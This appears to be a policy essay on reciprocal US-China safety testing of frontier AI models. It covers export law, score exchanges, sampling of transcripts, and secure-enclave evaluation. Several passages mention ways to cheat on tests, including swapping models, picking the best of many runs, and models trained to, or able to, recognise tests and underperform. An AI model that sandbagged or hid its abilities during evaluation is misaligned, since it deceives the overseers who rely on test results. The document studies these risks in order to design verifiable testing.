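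Sending weights abroad would give CAISI the most access, but under the draft it would need an ordinary export licence if the model were among the largest. MOFCOM would have little reason to license a transfer to the US Commerce Department. The Americans also have nothing comparable to offer, since no leading US developer is likely to let Beijing hold a copy of its best closed model.

### What reciprocity could mean

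Both governments want any exchange to be reciprocal. Bessent called in November for a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and MOFCOM speaks of equality and mutual benefit. Neither government has explained how reciprocity would apply to model tests.

#### The same access for both

In the most literal exchange, CAISI would query an unreleased Chinese model and a Chinese institute would query an unreleased American one. This could probably be done under Chinese law if the Chinese model stayed on its developer's servers. American law has no general ban on it, but developers could refuse and the Commerce Department could order it stopped.

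Equal access would also probably be worth more to China, because Chinese models have trailed the American frontier in CAISI's tests and Chinese testers would therefore see the stronger model. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers have argued that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system, an argument that people in Washington can easily interpret as pressure to hand over technology.

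The simplest way for a developer to cheat is to substitute another model. A tester using an API sees only answers, so the developer could connect the tester to a weaker or better-behaved version. The tester could repeat some questions after the public launch and look for differences, but the developer could attribute these to ordinary updates.

#### Different concessions of equal value

China could instead provide test results in exchange for something unrelated, such as looser chip controls or the removal of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence from the US export blacklist. Neither country's law rules out such a bargain, provided officials have discretion over what each side gives. The TikTok settlement was this kind of bargain.

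The difficulty is agreeing on what each side would give in return. A commentator quoted by Asia Times says that China cares most about access to technology and easier export controls, and that Washington won't compromise on either. That may be too pessimistic, since Washington has licensed some chip exports to China, but it tightened other chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

Warnings about software flaws might be easier to trade. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thinks Beijing fears that American companies will build powerful hacking models, deny China access to them, and leave its telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Washington could give Beijing early warning of flaws that American models find in widely used software. Intelligence agencies might object because they might want to use some of those flaws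 themselves.

Either side could cheat by sharing only selected results or by withdrawing its concession later. The United States can withdraw a chip licence after its officials have read China's test results, but China can't make those results secret again. China would probably want to receive what it was promised before sharing its results.

#### Each side tests its own models

Each government could also test its own developers' models and share the results with the other. This fits the law best because neither models nor foreign testers would cross a border. The Carnegie Endowment supports a similar approach, which it calls "AI safety in parallel". It argues that improving each country's ability to build AI safely matters far more than getting both to agree on the same measures. Contact between the two countries would help each improve its own work.

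A government reporting on its own companies has a reason to make them look good. It could run a test many times and report the most reassuring result. Trask and colleagues mention a leading developer that tried 27 private versions of its models on a public ranking site and then published the one that scored best.

Even an honest tester can get a false result if the model behaves differently during testing. A developer could train the model to fail questions about dangerous skills, or the model might recognise a test and perform below its ability. This problem affects all three forms of reciprocity, but it is hardest to detect when outsiders see only scores.

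### An exchange of 500 questions

Suppose CAISI and CAICT, the Chinese state-run tester, agree on 500 questions. Two hundred test whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent, 200 are openly malicious requests that a model should refuse, and 100 cover biology and hacking and are drawn from published sources. CAISI tests a closed American model and CAICT tests a closed Chinese one, such as ERNIE 5.0, both already on sale. On an agreed day, the two institutes exchange their scores and a signed description of how they got them.

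| Item | Chinese rules that might apply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | Data rules, secrecy review, draft controls on hacking tools | Allowed if they come from published sources and CAICT sends no test software |
| The test itself | No export rule, since the model and testers stay in China | No export approval needed |
| The scores | Article 36, if CAISI counts as a law enforcement body; secrecy review | Allowed in most cases; officials might hold back worrying biology or cyber scores |
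| The method description | The same rules, plus limits on export control information | Allowed if it omits chips, computing clusters and unpublished government plans |

The secrecy review is the weakest point because CAICT must check each item before releasing it, and if officials do this after seeing the scores, they can release only the good ones. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand which scores they will exchange, and announce any they withhold. Beijing could still classify a finding later, but the other side would know it was missing.

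An American developer might agree more readily to the release of a few scores for a model already on the market than to the release of a full report.

#### What the signature is worth

The method description should give the exact version of the model, its settings, the number of attempts per question, the marking rules and every complete run. The number of runs matters more than it may seem. If a model has an even chance on each of the 500 questions, its score has a standard deviation of:

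√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The lowest of 27 runs would then be about 4.5 points below the model's average by chance. A government that wanted its model to look less dangerous could report only that run. Changing the prompts or the test software could move the score much further.

A signature makes an official responsible for a false description, but it doesn't prove that the description is true. As a further check, both institutes could run the same questions on one model with public weights. A large difference between their results would reveal a fault in at least one institute's method. This check could catch an error like the one in Japan's first test of GLM-5.3.

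The description could also include a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's files. If the developer later published those files, anyone could confirm that they were the ones tested and run the questions again. More Chinese than American developers publish their weights, so this would work better for Chinese models, and Beijing might object to that imbalance.

#### If one side wants transcripts

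A request for all 500 transcripts would change the legal position, because some hacking and biology answers might need a CAC assessment or be barred from leaving China. CAICT would also have to check every transcript for secrets, and CAISI would need broader consent from its developer.

A sample of transcripts would be easier to clear. Suppose CAICT had marked 25 of the 500 answers wrongly. If CAISI chose 50 transcripts at random after the two sides exchanged scores, it would have about a 93% chance of seeing at least one mistake. The audit inspectors used a similar method when they chose files that Chinese officials hadn't had time to prepare. But if the sample left out the biology and hacking questions, CAICT could hide errors there without much risk.

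#### If one side wants API access before release

If CAISI asked to run the questions itself on an unreleased Chinese model trained on ordinary data, the draft export controls probably wouldn't prevent this. But the developer would need to consult the CAC and would see CAISI's questions as they arrived.

Beijing would almost certainly ask for the same access to an unreleased American model. An American developer would then have to let a Chinese state institute query its next product. The developer would probably refuse, and the exchange would fail before Chinese law became the main obstacle.

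### A government agreement naming the approving authority

An agreement between governments could state which Chinese body approves a test, what it may refuse and how quickly it must answer. No known published proposal suggests exactly this, but Asia Society comes close by arguing that both countries need institutions with the technical skill and enough authority to keep to an agreement. It suggests the talks could push China to concentrate testing in a few empowered members of CnAISDA, the network of Chinese AI safety institutions. The Center for American Progress proposes a working group, with a fixed date to meet, on how each country uses testing and restrictions to control the pace of AI.

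A single office for approvals would help most with Article 36, which doesn't name the approving authority. It would help less where several laws apply at once. For overseas investments, Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* notes that a company may have to satisfy export control and data law separately. The State Council would have to give that office the power to collect all the approvals, and the office still couldn't approve anything that a law forbids outright.

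A single office would also make it easier for Beijing to stop all exchanges at once during a trade dispute. That risk is probably worth taking, because a developer currently cannot get one answer covering all the rules.

Distrust could keep the two governments from signing such an agreement. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, describes a cycle in which each government treats the other's AI as a threat. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. A Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Officials on both sides could expect shared results to worsen this cycle. An agreement could limit the use of results to safety purposes, but neither government could easily ignore a serious danger it had learned about.

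### A site in a third country

The two sides could meet in a country that both trust, such as Singapore. A neutral host could keep the records and settle disputes about marking. *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) proposes something similar but doesn't name a place. Researchers would hold joint exercises to probe advanced models for misuse, under an academic or multilateral body with strict protection for intellectual property.

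However, sending weights to Singapore would still be an export under Chinese law, and the Manus case shows that moving technology there doesn't put it out of Beijing's reach. The travel limits on Chinese AI specialists would also cause problems.

A better arrangement would put the testers in Singapore and keep the models in their home countries. Both teams could query the models through APIs and compare their scoring in the same room. This would avoid exporting weights, but American developers would still have to give Chinese testers access to their models.

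### Hiding the weights and the questions

Trask and colleagues, who include staff of Google and several testing organisations, describe a test in which the developer never sees the questions and the tester never sees the weights. It uses a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The procedure is as follows:

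1. One party starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. The chip signs a hash of the software inside, and both parties check that it matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester uploads the questions and the marking code.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of its own, provided the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out.
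5. When both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a 2024 test of an earlier version by the UK's AI institute and Anthropic. They used an old public model, GPT-2, and public biology questions, so neither side had a secret to protect. The 2026 pilot used a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and private questions that no model had been exposed to. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also used its own private questions to test the Google model.

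Hiding the test questions makes some cheating harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer can't train a model to underperform on particular tasks without knowing what they are. The paper proposes security hardware that would also prove that the test ran on the right model. But a model that had learned to recognise tests in general could still hide its abilities.

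The legal benefit depends on where the enclave is. Putting it in the United States would still require the weights to leave China, and MOFCOM has offered no exception for encrypted copies. If it were in China, the weights would stay there and CAISI could send its questions encrypted. Only the scores would leave the enclave, subject to the same rules as in the 500-question exchange.

Trust is a bigger problem, because an enclave protects its users only if the chip maker and the computer's owner don't collude against them. The pilot ran on American chips in Google's cloud, and Google's services verified the chip's signature. A Chinese ministry would have reason to doubt that arrangement if the tester were the US government, and CAISI would doubt an enclave built on Chinese chips. Putting American chips in a Chinese data centre would divide control between the two countries. This may be legally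 possible, since AsiaOne reports that China can buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, and the H200 is from the same family as the chip in the pilot.

The pilot also fell short of its own design. The engineers couldn't rebuild Google's model using only open software, so the tester had to accept some code that nobody outside Google had inspected. The test ran on a single GPU, but a model with 2 trillion parameters would need many. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger bottleneck than computing power. They encountered this bottleneck even though the organisations involved were already cooperating, and a test between China and the United States would add security officials from both governments to every review.
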